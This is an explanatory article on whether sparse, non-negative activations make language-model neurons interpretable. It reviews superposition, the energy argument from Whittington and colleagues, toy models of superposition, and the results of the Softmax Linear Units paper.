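# Sparse and non-negative activations as a route to interpretable language models

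## What are sparse and non-negative activations, and what problem are they meant to solve?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. To make each prediction, it computes many intermediate numbers called activations. Activations are sparse if nearly all of them are zero on any one input, and non-negative if none can fall below zero. Most current language models have neither property. Some researchers build both into a model, hoping that each internal unit will then stand for one thing a person can recognise, such as German text or a loud noise in a story.

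Work on sparse and non-negative activations is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a network produces its outputs by studying its internal parts. Much of the motive is safety, since people who understand the parts might foresee failures. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) compares a network's parameters, the numbers set during training, to a compiled computer program, and its activations to the program's variables. Following a line of code requires knowing what its variables stand for.

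### One token through a transformer block

The transformer is the standard design for language models. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small one on children's stories and gave it the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a vector to each position, here a list of 256 numbers. Each vector, such as the one for the last token, "to", passes through a stack of blocks, and every layer in every block adds its output to the vector. This running total is called the residual stream.

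A block has an attention layer and an MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron). Attention brings in information from earlier positions, so that the vector at "to" can come to reflect the fact that Jack is hungry. The MLP layer then processes the vector at "to" by itself. Leaving out normalisation and a constant term, the equation that Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, give for this step is

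h′ = h + W₂ σ(W₁h + b)

where h is the vector before the layer and h′ the vector after it. The matrix W₁ turns h into a longer list with one number for each neuron, and b shifts each number by a fixed amount. The nonlinearity σ is a simple function that acts on each number separately, and its output is the neuron's activation. W₂ turns the list of activations back into a vector of the original length.

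Row i of W₁ is the pattern that neuron i matches against the residual stream, and column i of W₂ is the vector it contributes to the stream. Korznikov and colleagues call these the neuron's key and value. If neuron i has activation aᵢ and value vᵢ, the layer's output is a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … , with one term per neuron. A neuron with zero activation therefore contributes nothing at that token, and a neuron with a negative activation subtracts a multiple of its value vector. After the last block, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. In Jack's case, "eat" gets 0.98.

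### Which activations can be zero, and which can be negative

That depends on the activation function σ. Suppose a layer has four neurons, and W₁ gives them the inputs 3, 0.5, −0.5 and −4. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) keeps positive inputs and replaces negative ones with exactly zero. The GELU, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, multiplies an input x by the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution is at or below x. Large positive inputs pass almost unchanged, and very negative ones become almost zero. Moderately negative inputs give small negative outputs, no lower than about −0.17.

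Gated units add a second matrix alongside W₁, so that each neuron receives two numbers from the residual stream. SwiGLU, one of [several variants that Shazeer (2020) tested in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*], passes the first number through a curve much like the GELU and multiplies the result by the second number, which can have any size and either sign. ReGLU uses a ReLU instead of that curve. Let the second numbers be −2, 1, 3 and −5.

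| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −4 |
| ReLU | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GELU | 3.00 | 0.35 | −0.15 | −0.0001 |
| SwiGLU | −5.72 | 0.31 | −0.57 | 0.36 |
| ReGLU | −6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

GELU's negative outputs are small enough to nearly ignore, but SwiGLU's are not, since the neuron with the largest input outputs −5.72.

Builders of language models nevertheless moved to gated units because these predict text better. Shazeer compared models with equal parameters and equal computation, cutting each gated layer from 3,072 neurons to 2,048 to make up for its extra matrix. The log-perplexity on held-out text, a measure of prediction error, was 1.677 with ReLU, 1.679 with GELU and 1.636 with SwiGLU. ReGLU reached 1.645, so most of the gain seems to come from the gating and little from the smooth curve. Shazeer had no explanation for the gain.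 *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the open models that use SwiGLU.

### Why single neurons are worth reading at all

The residual stream has coordinates too, 256 of them in the small model above, but in theory they have no individual meaning. Every layer reads from the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another. Suppose we rotate the stream with a matrix R and multiply W₁ by the inverse rotation. The neurons receive the same inputs, since (W₁R⁻¹)(Rh) = W₁h. If we adjust all the other matrices to match, the model makes the same predictions even though the stream's coordinates now hold different numbers.

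Inside the MLP layer, rotating the activations before the nonlinearity and rotating them back afterwards can change the result, because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. For example, a ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. Elhage and colleagues call coordinates that the computation singles out in this way a privileged basis, and they reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates of that kind. A privileged basis makes it plausible, but does not guarantee, that a feature, meaning a property of the input that the model represents, lines up with one neuron.

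The theory about the residual stream also doesn't fully match trained models, in which some coordinates do behave differently from others. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tentatively attributed this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron that responds to a single feature is called monosemantic. Gurnee and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, and found neurons that fire on French text and little else. Holding one such neuron at zero in a model with 70 million parameters raised the prediction error on French text by 8 per cent and barely changed it on other text. Gurnee and colleagues stress how hard it is to prove that a neuron is monosemantic, because any search could miss a very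 rare second feature.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Someone who sees this neuron fire learns very little about the input. Sparse and non-negative activations are meant to solve this problem.

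The leading explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. A layer with n neurons can have only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly at right angles. Because these directions overlap slightly, the features interfere with each other. The interference does little harm if most features are absent most of the time, since two overlapping features are then seldom active together.

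Gurnee and colleagues found an apparent case of this with the phrase "social security", whose meaning neither word has alone. Three neurons in the same layer fire on the phrase and mostly do not fire when only one of the words appears. Each also fires on many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. But these phrases differ from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed.

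Superposition is a hypothesis about what causes the polysemanticity observed in neurons, but neurons can be polysemantic without it. For example, if German text sets two neurons to (2, 1) and legal text sets them to (1, 2), both neurons respond to both features and are therefore polysemantic. But two features fit into two dimensions, and a linear map recovers each of them exactly, so neither is in superposition. A neuron may also track a single property for which the human reader has no concept, and so only look polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues, who call superposition "one potential cause", argue that neurons can take on several meanings even in models where superposition is impossible. If they are right, a design that removes superposition need not remove polysemanticity.

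### Sparse in what sense?

Several properties go by similar names, and each can occur without the others.

Features are sparse in the data if each one is present in only a small share of all text. For example, most text is not Korean and contains no HTTP request, regardless of which network is trained on it. Activation sparsity is a property of the network, and means that few neurons are non-zero on any one input. Under superposition, each neuron helps represent many features, so neurons can often be non-zero even though each feature is rare.

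Weight sparsity means that most entries in a model's weight matrices are zero for every input, but it does not restrict the activations. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) includes an example from a weight-sparse model, a neuron that detects speech verbs such as "whispered" and "announced". The input to its GELU reaches 3.9 on those verbs and falls as low as −7.2, mostly on the words "is" and "are", with an average of −2.0. A GELU turns −2.0 into about −0.05, so sparse weights alone do not make an activation exactly zero or keep it from going negative.

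Non-negativity restricts only the sign of an activation. A layer with the activations 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 is non-negative but not sparse, because none of them is zero. Activations can also be sparse without being non-negative, as in the ReGLU row of the table, where half the entries are zero and one is −6.

### How researchers test readability

The oldest test of whether a neuron is interpretable is to have people look at text that activates it. In the version used by Elhage and colleagues, some of the authors served as evaluators. For each neuron, an evaluator typically saw 20 text snippets on which it fired strongly, with the tokens shaded by the strength of the firing. The evaluator had one to two minutes, and marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest firings. For each model size, they judged 60 neurons from an ordinary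 model and 60 from a modified one, in random order and without knowing which model each neuron came from. The authors later became more pessimistic about the measure because it covers only strong firings.

The AutoInterp score tests whether a language model's description of a neuron predicts which texts make the neuron fire. In the version that Korznikov and colleagues used, GPT-4o-mini read the texts on which a neuron fires most strongly and described what they have in common. Using only that description, it then sorted 20 new texts by whether the neuron fires on them. The neuron fired on ten of these texts, which the researchers sampled in proportion to how strongly it fired, and did not fire on the other ten. The score is the share of texts that the model sorts correctly, averaged over 100 randomly chosen neurons, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect descriptions would give 1.

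Circuit size is the number of neurons needed to produce a behaviour. For Jack's prompt, Korznikov and colleagues ranked the neurons by their causal effect on the probability of "eat" and searched for a small group that could produce that answer. They judged each group by two ratios. Faithfulness is the probability of "eat" with every neuron outside the group set to zero, divided by the probability in the intact model. Completeness is the same ratio with only the group itself set to zero, so a lower number is better. A group of 11 neurons reached a faithfulness of about 0.95 and a completeness of 0.2. Alone, it gives "eat" a probability of roughly 0.94, and without it the probability drops from 0.98 to about 0.19. Removing 11 random neurons changes almost nothing. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the neurons outside the group were, on balance, lowering the probability of "eat".

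However, a small circuit does not prove that a model has a special design. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control a language model's behaviour on a standard test of subject–verb agreement, with no extra training to make the neurons readable. A neuron count is therefore informative only when compared with the count for an ordinary model on the same task.

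### The proposal

One response to polysemantic neurons is to leave the model alone and train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite its activations as a sparse sum of learned directions. Korznikov and colleagues object that nobody can then check whether those directions are the model's own working parts or products of the method. The other response is to constrain the model itself from the beginning of training. Their MLP layer computes

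W₂ · TopK(ReLU(W₁h))

where the ReLU removes negative values and TopK keeps the K largest of what remains and sets the rest to zero. Their main model has five layers with 8,192 neurons each, and K is 8. At any token, then, at most 40 of its 40,960 neurons are active. Someone who wants to know what a layer did at the word "to" has at most eight value vectors to look up, all with positive strengths, where an ordinary layer would have thousands with mixed signs.

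A short list of active neurons is no easier to read if each neuron on it still has five meanings. Sparsity and non-negativity also need separate evidence. The dense models that Korznikov and colleagues use for comparison keep the ReLU, so a difference in readability between them and the sparse model can be evidence that sparsity helps, but not that non-negativity does. In Shazeer's results, a plain ReLU layer already performs slightly worse than a gated one, and a model that may use only eight neurons at a time probably needs a much wider layer to compensate, or else it will predict text less well.

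## Why would sparse, non-negative activations give each neuron one meaning?

Well before transformers, researchers had found that sparsity and non-negativity could each produce recognisable parts on their own. Lee and Seung (1999), in *Learning the Parts of Objects by Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, approximated photographs of faces as weighted sums of a small set of learned images, and allowed no negative numbers in the weights or the images. The learned images looked like noses, mouths and eyes. Principal component analysis, an older method that permits subtraction, produced ghostly whole faces. It can start from a whole face and cancel the parts that don't fit, but a method that can only add has to assemble the face from pieces.

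In *Emergence of Simple-Cell Receptive Field Properties by Learning a Sparse Code for Natural Images*, Olshausen and Field (1996) allowed coefficients to be positive or negative and instead penalised codes in which many were active. From patches of natural scenes, their method learned short edges at particular places and angles, much like the patterns that drive neurons in the visual cortex.

Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012) applied both constraints to word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent word meanings, and *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2018) did the same with a sparse autoencoder. Both groups showed people the top few words for one coordinate and a word that scored low on it, then asked them to pick the odd one out. People managed this more often than with ordinary word vectors, so the coordinates were more coherent. But both groups imposed sparsity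 and non-negativity together, so we can't tell from their results which of the two helped.

### The argument from energy

In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) give a mathematical reason why non-negativity could matter. They start from the facts that biological neurons cannot have negative firing rates and that firing uses energy, and they measure the energy a code uses by its average squared activity.

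Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and a layer has two neurons to represent them. If each neuron carries one feature, its average squared activity is 1/3, and the layer's total is 2/3. Now rotate the code by 45 degrees, so that the neurons carry

(x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2

Both neurons now respond to both features. The next layer can rotate the code back, so no information is lost. Rotation does not change the length of a vector, so the total is still 2/3. If negative activations are allowed, there is no reason to prefer the readable code.

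The second neuron, however, goes negative whenever x₂ is larger than x₁, and reaches −0.71 when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1. To keep it at or above zero, the layer must add a constant 0.71. This raises the neuron's average activity from zero to 0.71, which adds 0.71², or 1/2, to the energy. The rotated code therefore has an energy of 7/6, compared with 2/3 for the code with one feature per neuron.

The general proof follows the same steps. Let every feature vary by at most a on either side of its mean, with variance σ², and let Mⱼₖ be the weight of feature k in neuron j. Independent features will sometimes all take their worst values at once, so neuron j needs an offset of a times the sum of its absolute weights. Adding the squared offsets to the variance gives

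energy = (1 + a²/σ²) C + a² Σⱼ Σₖ≠ₗ |Mⱼₖ| |Mⱼₗ|

where C is the total variance of the activations. Among codes with the same C, only the second term differs. It is zero exactly when no neuron gives weight to two features. In the example, a is 1/2, σ² is 1/12 and C is 1/6, so the first term is 2/3 for both codes and the second is 0 for one and 1/2 for the other.

The argument assumes that the features are independent and that there is at least one neuron for each. Training must also penalise activity, because otherwise the offset would not increase the loss. Finally, it must not be possible to avoid the penalty by shrinking all the activations and enlarging the weights applied to them, so Whittington and colleagues fix either the total variance or the size of those weights.

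They also trained small networks to test this in practice. In one experiment, a network with one hidden layer received a scrambled mixture of six independent variables and had to compute a linear function of those variables. When the activations had to be non-negative and both activity and weights were penalized, separate groups of neurons came to represent separate variables, even though the network never received the variables unmixed. When any one of these three constraints was removed, individual neurons still represented mixtures of variables.

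### Where the energy argument breaks down

The published version of the theorem for scrambled inputs was wrong, and the corrected version matters for language models. Whittington and colleagues left out the assumption that the activations are a linear function of the features. Without it the theorem fails, because a ReLU can avoid negative numbers with a smaller penalty than an offset can.

Their counterexample encodes two features, each between −1 and 1, in four neurons. It rotates the features by 45 degrees and gives each rotated coordinate two neurons, one that fires when the coordinate is positive and one that fires when it is negative. Every neuron responds to both features, yet the energy is 2/3, half that of the best linear code with read-out weights of the same size. They also prove that no non-negative code with weights of this size can use less energy.

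The same split gives an energy of 2/3 at any angle of rotation, including zero. So once a layer can split coordinates this way, minimising energy no longer favours neurons that respond to one feature. In the example with features between 0 and 1, splitting the second neuron lowers the energy from 7/6 back to 2/3, but requires a third neuron and its outgoing weights.

An MLP layer with a ReLU can do this. The theorem therefore does not cover language models, and the evidence for nonlinear networks comes from experiments. Whittington and colleagues trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers, and every layer separated the variables when the inputs were a linear mixture. When they cubed the inputs, so that the network had to undo a nonlinear distortion, the early layers stayed mixed and only the later ones separated the variables. These results are encouraging, but the networks had six known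 variables and explicit penalties on activity and weights.

Independence turns out to be a stricter requirement than necessary. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out exactly which datasets favour separate neurons in the linear case. What matters most is whether features reach their extreme values together. Suppose a mixed neuron needs an offset b, and two separate neurons would need b′ and b″. If the features are uncorrelated, mixing is cheaper when

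b² < b′² + b″²

If the two features sometimes take their worst values at the same time, b has to equal b′ + b″, and a mixed code is worse than a separate one. If they never do so in the data, b can be smaller and the mixed code may be better. Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset in which removing a single data point changed the best code from separate to mixed.

The same pattern appeared in a nonlinear network that took an image with one lit pixel as input and output both the region containing the pixel and its position within that region. Removing extreme combinations of region and position from the training data made individual neurons mix the two variables much more. Making the variables equally dependent while keeping the extreme combinations increased mixing less.

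Features of text often lack such combinations, because many features are special cases of others. For example, suppose 10 per cent of texts are in Korean and 2 per cent are Korean poems, and that a feature is 1 when present and 0 otherwise. A code with one neuron for Korean and another for Korean poetry has a total energy of 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12. A code with one neuron for Korean poetry and another for all other Korean text has a total energy of only 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.10. The second neuron in this code computes "Korean minus Korean poetry", which mixes two features but needs no offset to stay non-negative, because every Korean poem is Korean text. A person could still interpret this neuron easily, but someone looking for one neuron that fires on all Korean text would not find it.

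### What sparsity adds

Whittington and colleagues also tested whether sparsity could separate features without non-negativity. They penalised the sum of absolute activations (an L1 penalty), which pushes small activations to zero. The penalty did not separate any of their independent variables, and they conclude that ReLUs separate features because they forbid negative values, not because they make activations sparse.

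If two independent features are uniform between −1 and 1, the average L1 penalty is slightly lower when each neuron mixes them. The features' values fill a square, while codes with equal L1 penalty form a diamond. Rotating the square by 45 degrees aligns it with the diamond, which lowers the average penalty from 1, with one feature per neuron, to about 0.94.

But those features are almost never zero, whereas most features of text are usually absent. If only one feature is present, with strength x, giving it its own neuron incurs an L1 penalty of x. The rotated code spreads it over two neurons at x/√2 each, for a total penalty of about 1.41x. For features that are rare and seldom coincide, the L1 penalty is therefore lower when each has its own neuron. Whittington and colleagues observed this in the extreme case of six categories of which exactly one is present at a time, where either an L1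 penalty or non-negativity with the energy penalties separated the categories. Their negative result about sparsity concerns dense features, so it is little evidence about rare features such as an HTTP request.

### Two features in one hidden unit

So far there have been enough neurons to go round. Under superposition there are not, and then the sign of an activation becomes a valuable resource. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this with a network that squeezes a list of features x through a narrower hidden layer and tries to recover them:

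h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature is zero most of the time and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The ReLU acts on the output, and the hidden values h can be positive or negative.

Suppose a network has two features and one hidden unit. It can store the first feature with weight +1 and the second with weight −1, so the hidden value is x₁ − x₂. The output uses the same two weights, and b is zero.

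| Features (x₁, x₂) | Hidden value | Output without a ReLU | Output with a ReLU | Output if the hidden unit also has a ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, −0.8) | (0.8, 0) | (0.8, 0) |
| (0, 0.6) | −0.6 | (−0.6, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) | (0, 0) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.2 | (0.2, −0.2) | (0.2, 0) | (0.2, 0) |

Without a ReLU, each feature produces a spurious negative value for the other. The output ReLU clips that value to zero, so the interference is harmless when only one feature is present. When both are present, the network gets both wrong, but this is rare. If each feature appears independently 10 per cent of the time, both appear together 1 per cent of the time, and the average squared error of the packed code is about 0.003. A network that stores only the first feature and guesses a constant for the second has an error of about 0.031.

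Larger versions of this model stored more features in the same number of dimensions when the features were rarer. With five features and two hidden dimensions, the network stored only the two most important features when all five were always present. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 per cent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

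Making the hidden unit non-negative rules out packing two features at +1 and −1. As the last column of the table shows, the second feature never reaches the output. But the network can still use this packing if it can add an offset, because a hidden value of 1 + x₁ − x₂ is never negative and the output layer can subtract the 1 again. Elhage and colleagues observed this when they gave the hidden layer a ReLU and a bias. The network learned only positive biases, which kept the neurons in the range where a ReLU changes nothing.

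The offset leaves the neuron active at 1 on every input that contains neither feature, which is most inputs. A penalty on activity discourages this, and a limit on how many neurons may fire prevents the network from doing it in every neuron. Probably the best reason to want both properties in the same model is that non-negativity stops a neuron from using its sign to store a second feature, and sparsity stops the network from restoring the sign with an offset.

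### Non-negative neurons can still share features

Non-negativity prevents a neuron from using opposite signs for different features, but neurons can still share features by firing in combinations. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with ten features, five hidden ReLU neurons and no hidden bias, and kept the best of 1,000 runs at each level of feature sparsity. When features were present at least half the time, each neuron represented one feature and the network did not represent the other five. When features were present between about 20 and 50 per cent of the time, three neurons still represented one feature each, while the other two shared three features in a kind of binary code.

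When features were present at most 4 per cent of the time, every feature had its own pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, enough for all ten features. Each neuron belongs to four pairs, so it has several meanings even though every activation in this network is non-negative.

This hidden layer had nothing useful to compute, so Elhage and colleagues repeated the test with a task that needs the ReLU, which was to output the absolute values of 100 features using 40 neurons. Each neuron again responded to one feature when features were common, and all the neurons were highly polysemantic when each feature appeared once in a thousand inputs. At intermediate frequencies, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Such a neuron appears to have one meaning if you inspect only its strongest activations.

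In these toy models, neurons tend to take on several meanings when features are rare, even though rarity is also what makes a sparse code possible. Activation sparsity discourages this sharing, because a feature stored in a pair of neurons needs both to be active, while a feature with a dedicated neuron needs only one. Elhage and colleagues report that an L1 penalty on the hidden activations removes superposition from their toy models but raises the loss. In effect, the network stops representing features below a certain importance.

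### Equal loss, different neurons

That higher loss might be unavoidable, or it might occur only because the model has too few neurons. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) varied the number of neurons separately from the number of features and found cases where neurons were readable without increasing the loss.

The data had 512 features, each present with probability 1/64, so an input contained eight on average. A fixed random matrix compressed these into 64 numbers, which were the network's only input. The network had one layer of neurons, usually 1,024 with a ReLU. Its task was either to recover the original 512 features, to produce a different random compression of them, or to recover the absolute values of features that could be positive or negative.

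Because Jermyn and colleagues had made the features themselves, they could measure which features each neuron responded to instead of asking people or language models to describe the neuron. They switched on one feature at a time at full strength and recorded each neuron's response. A neuron's score is its largest response divided by the sum of its positive responses to all features. For example, a neuron that responds with 3 to one feature, 1 to another and 0 to the rest scores 0.75. They called a neuron monosemantic if it scored above 0.999, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary.

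On the recovery task, networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss with very different neurons. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, another five had two, and the last four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. All of these networks used ReLUs, so non-negativity cannot explain the difference. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively think that the networks settled into different minima of the loss.

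The monosemantic neurons also had negative biases. A neuron's bias is the constant it adds to its input before the ReLU. Representing 512 features with only 64 numbers makes the features interfere, so a neuron tuned to one feature also receives small positive inputs from many others. A negative bias pushes those small inputs below zero, where the ReLU removes them, while the input from the neuron's own feature is large enough to stay above zero.

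Jermyn and colleagues then produced such neurons on purpose by starting all the biases near −1. Typical inputs at the start of training were only about 0.125, so no neuron fired and the network could not learn. They let the biases shrink slowly towards zero until neurons began to fire, and stopped this for the second half of training so that it would not affect the final result. Networks trained this way became highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried. The method produced about the same monosemanticity as the best L1-penalised network, with lower loss.

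Whether the loss rose depended on the number of neurons:

| Neurons in the layer | Loss with a negative starting bias, compared with a starting bias near zero |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | no visible difference |
| 256 to 512 | slightly higher |
| more than 512 | lower |

When a network has more neurons than features, it can give each feature its own neuron, and this interpretable solution is also the better one. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively suggest that polysemanticity compensates for having too few neurons. However, wider layers need more computation, and when the researchers tried to reduce it by removing connections at random, the loss rose significantly.

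The other tasks gave similar results. On the absolute-value task, the more monosemantic networks had lower loss, but a negative starting bias reliably produced them only when the learning rate was high or the biases shrank slowly.

Even the most readable networks kept a block of neurons that responded to most features. This block had about 65 neurons, close to the number of input dimensions, which was 64. Jermyn and colleagues found that these neurons together compute a rough linear copy of the features, which adjusts the network's confidence in its output. When features became so common that a typical input contained about 128 of them, twice the number of input dimensions, almost no monosemantic neurons remained.

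Strict non-negativity does not seem to have been essential. Starting with a negative bias also worked with the GELU, which lets small negative values through, although the bias then had to start close to −1. A threshold that suppresses weak inputs may matter more than preventing all negative activations. It is also unclear how far these results carry over to text. The toy tasks use squared error, while language models train on the probability they give to the next token. Bricken and colleagues argue that training on next-token probability can itself reward polysemantic neurons.

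### Positivity alone in a language model

Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic also found a direct counterexample to the idea that non-negativity is enough. Their neuron with four unrelated meanings, including academic citations and Korean text, comes from a transformer with a single block. Its MLP layer has 512 neurons and uses an ordinary ReLU, so none of their activations can be negative. They trained the model on 100 billion tokens, so a lack of data probably doesn't explain the neuron's mixed meanings.

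This is consistent with the argument from energy, because the model does not meet the argument's conditions. Its training objective rewarded only text prediction and did not penalize activity. The model also seems to have had far too few neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of the layer's 512 neurons and obtained 4,096 features, most of them fairly interpretable. The model could still be more readable than one with signed activations would have been. Testing this would require training a second model that differs only in allowing negative values, then comparing the two neuron by neuron.

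## What did the softmax linear unit change, and what did it hide?

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues encouraged sparse activations without requiring them to be non-negative. They replaced the usual activation function with one that favours a few strongly active neurons over many weakly active ones. They tested it on language models of up to 50 billion parameters, so the results are better evidence about real models than results from toy networks.

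### How the softmax linear unit works

The GELU is approximately x · sigmoid(1.7x), where the sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The sigmoid sets what fraction of a neuron's input passes through, and this fraction depends on that neuron's input alone. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, uses a softmax instead:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x), where softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ))

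Here x is the list of inputs to all n neurons in the layer. The softmax gives each neuron a positive share, and the neuron multiplies its input by that share. The shares add up to 1, so a strong input to one neuron shrinks the other neurons' shares and weakens their outputs. Neuroscientists call this kind of competition lateral inhibition.

The first three rows below are examples from the paper, shown here with less rounding. The last row uses the four inputs from the earlier comparison of ReLU and GELU.

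| Inputs | SoLU outputs |
|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
| (3, 0.5, −0.5, −4) | (2.69, 0.04, −0.01, −0.003) |

In the first row, the two strong neurons keep almost half of their input and the two weak ones lose nearly all of theirs. The second and third rows show why SoLU might discourage superposition. A feature with its own neuron passes almost unchanged, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size. The spread feature starts out weaker in this example, but it would shrink by the same factor if it started out equally strong. The vector (2, 2, 2, 2) is as long as (4, 0, 0, 0), and SoLU reduces its length from 4 to 1. A network therefore gets a stronger signal by putting each feature in a single neuron.

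In the last row, the GELU would give the middle two neurons 0.35 and −0.15. SoLU brings both much closer to zero, but its sparsity is approximate, because an output is exactly zero only if the input is. Negative inputs also still give negative outputs. These are usually tiny, because a neuron with a negative input gets a small share when others have positive inputs. But they have no fixed lower bound. Four inputs of −5, for example, would give four outputs of −1.25. Experiments with SoLU therefore provide evidence about approximate sparsity, but not about non-negativity.

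### The performance penalty and the layer that removed it

On its own, SoLU made models noticeably worse at predicting text. In preliminary experiments, a SoLU model typically performed like an ordinary model 30 to 50 per cent smaller, and the gap was wider for larger models. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that superposition would explain this, since a network that packs many features into few neurons should get worse when it can no longer do so. They also doubted that companies would accept this drop in performance when training a large model already cost millions of dollars.

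They removed the penalty by adding a LayerNorm, a standard component that rescales a list of numbers. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, breaks it into four steps:

1. Subtract the list's mean from every number.
2. Divide every number by the list's standard deviation.
3. Multiply each number by a learned scale.
4. Add a learned constant to each number.

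Transformers already apply a LayerNorm when a layer reads from the residual stream. The extra one sits inside the MLP layer, between the neurons and the matrix W₂, so the layer's output becomes

W₂ LN(SoLU(W₁h + b))

Elhage and colleagues added it because they thought it might correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. It helped much more than a small correction would. They trained pairs of models, with and without SoLU, from 1 layer to 64 layers and from 10 million to 50 billion parameters. Every SoLU model performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size. In most cases, the losses of the two models in a pair differed by at most about 0.01 nats (the unit of prediction error in these experiments), out of a total between 1.6 and 3. For the largest model, SoLU had the same effect as a 1 per cent increase in size, which is well within the noise.

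A model can match another's total loss and still be weaker at a particular skill, so "Softmax Linear Units" also reports results on seven standard tests, including reading, science questions, trivia and arithmetic. The SoLU models seemed better than the ordinary models at arithmetic and worse at trivia, with no consistent pattern across the other tests. The comparison may slightly understate SoLU's performance, because the training settings came from earlier work on the ordinary models and were not tuned for SoLU. SoLU slowed training by less than 1 per cent.

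### What the evaluators found

The blinded study described earlier tested whether the neurons were still easier to interpret once performance was restored. Evaluators examined 60 ordinary and 60 SoLU neurons at five model sizes (1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers), spending a minute or two on each neuron. For the SoLU models, they looked at activations before the extra LayerNorm.

*Softmax Linear Units* reports that in models with up to 40 layers, about 35 per cent of ordinary neurons and about 60 per cent of SoLU neurons were judged interpretable. With 240 neurons of each kind, this gap is too large and consistent to be chance. In the 64-layer model, which has about 50 billion parameters, the figures were 33 and 42 per cent. With only 60 neurons of each kind, the difference is about five neurons and could easily be chance, so it is unclear whether SoLU helped in the largest model.

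Elhage and colleagues don't know why the gain shrank, but they suggest two reasons. Neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which an evaluator is less likely to recognise in two minutes even though the neurons are still interpretable. Alternatively, something about deep models or their training may weaken SoLU's effect. The first explanation fits their impression that the 64-layer model represented more sophisticated concepts. But it does not fully explain why the ordinary model's score barely fell, unless most of that model's interpretable neurons represented simple concepts to begin with.

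As a control for the extra LayerNorm, Elhage and colleagues also trained a 16-layer model that had the LayerNorm but not SoLU, and evaluators judged 60 of its neurons. The share they found interpretable was about halfway between those of the ordinary model and the SoLU model. So perhaps half of the gain at this size came from the LayerNorm, which the researchers had added for a different reason. This estimate is rough, since the halfway point is only seven or eight neurons from either model's result. The study includes no figure for SoLU without the LayerNorm, although the researchers' early impression was that SoLU alone made neurons much easier to interpret.

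The result also depended on the evaluator. Two of the three rated about 40 per cent of ordinary neurons and 60 per cent of SoLU neurons interpretable. The third rated a similar share of SoLU neurons interpretable, but only about 20 per cent of ordinary ones. After the researchers revealed which neurons came from which model, it seemed that this evaluator had been less willing to ignore weak activations. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a stricter definition of interpretability might therefore show a larger benefit, though they hesitate to infer much from this difference.

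A less flattering explanation is that SoLU makes weak activations harder to see. Suppose a neuron receives an input of 3 from one token and 2 from another, and the softmax total is the same for both. With GELU, the outputs are about 3.0 and 1.95, so the second is about two-thirds of the first. With SoLU, the second is only a quarter of the first. An evaluator looking at tokens shaded by activation would be less likely to notice the second token, even if it were unrelated to the neuron's apparent meaning.

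### What people could read in the models

The researchers also explored the SoLU models without a fixed procedure. They report that they had previously been unable to find most of what they saw, but they did not systematically compare these findings with ordinary models.

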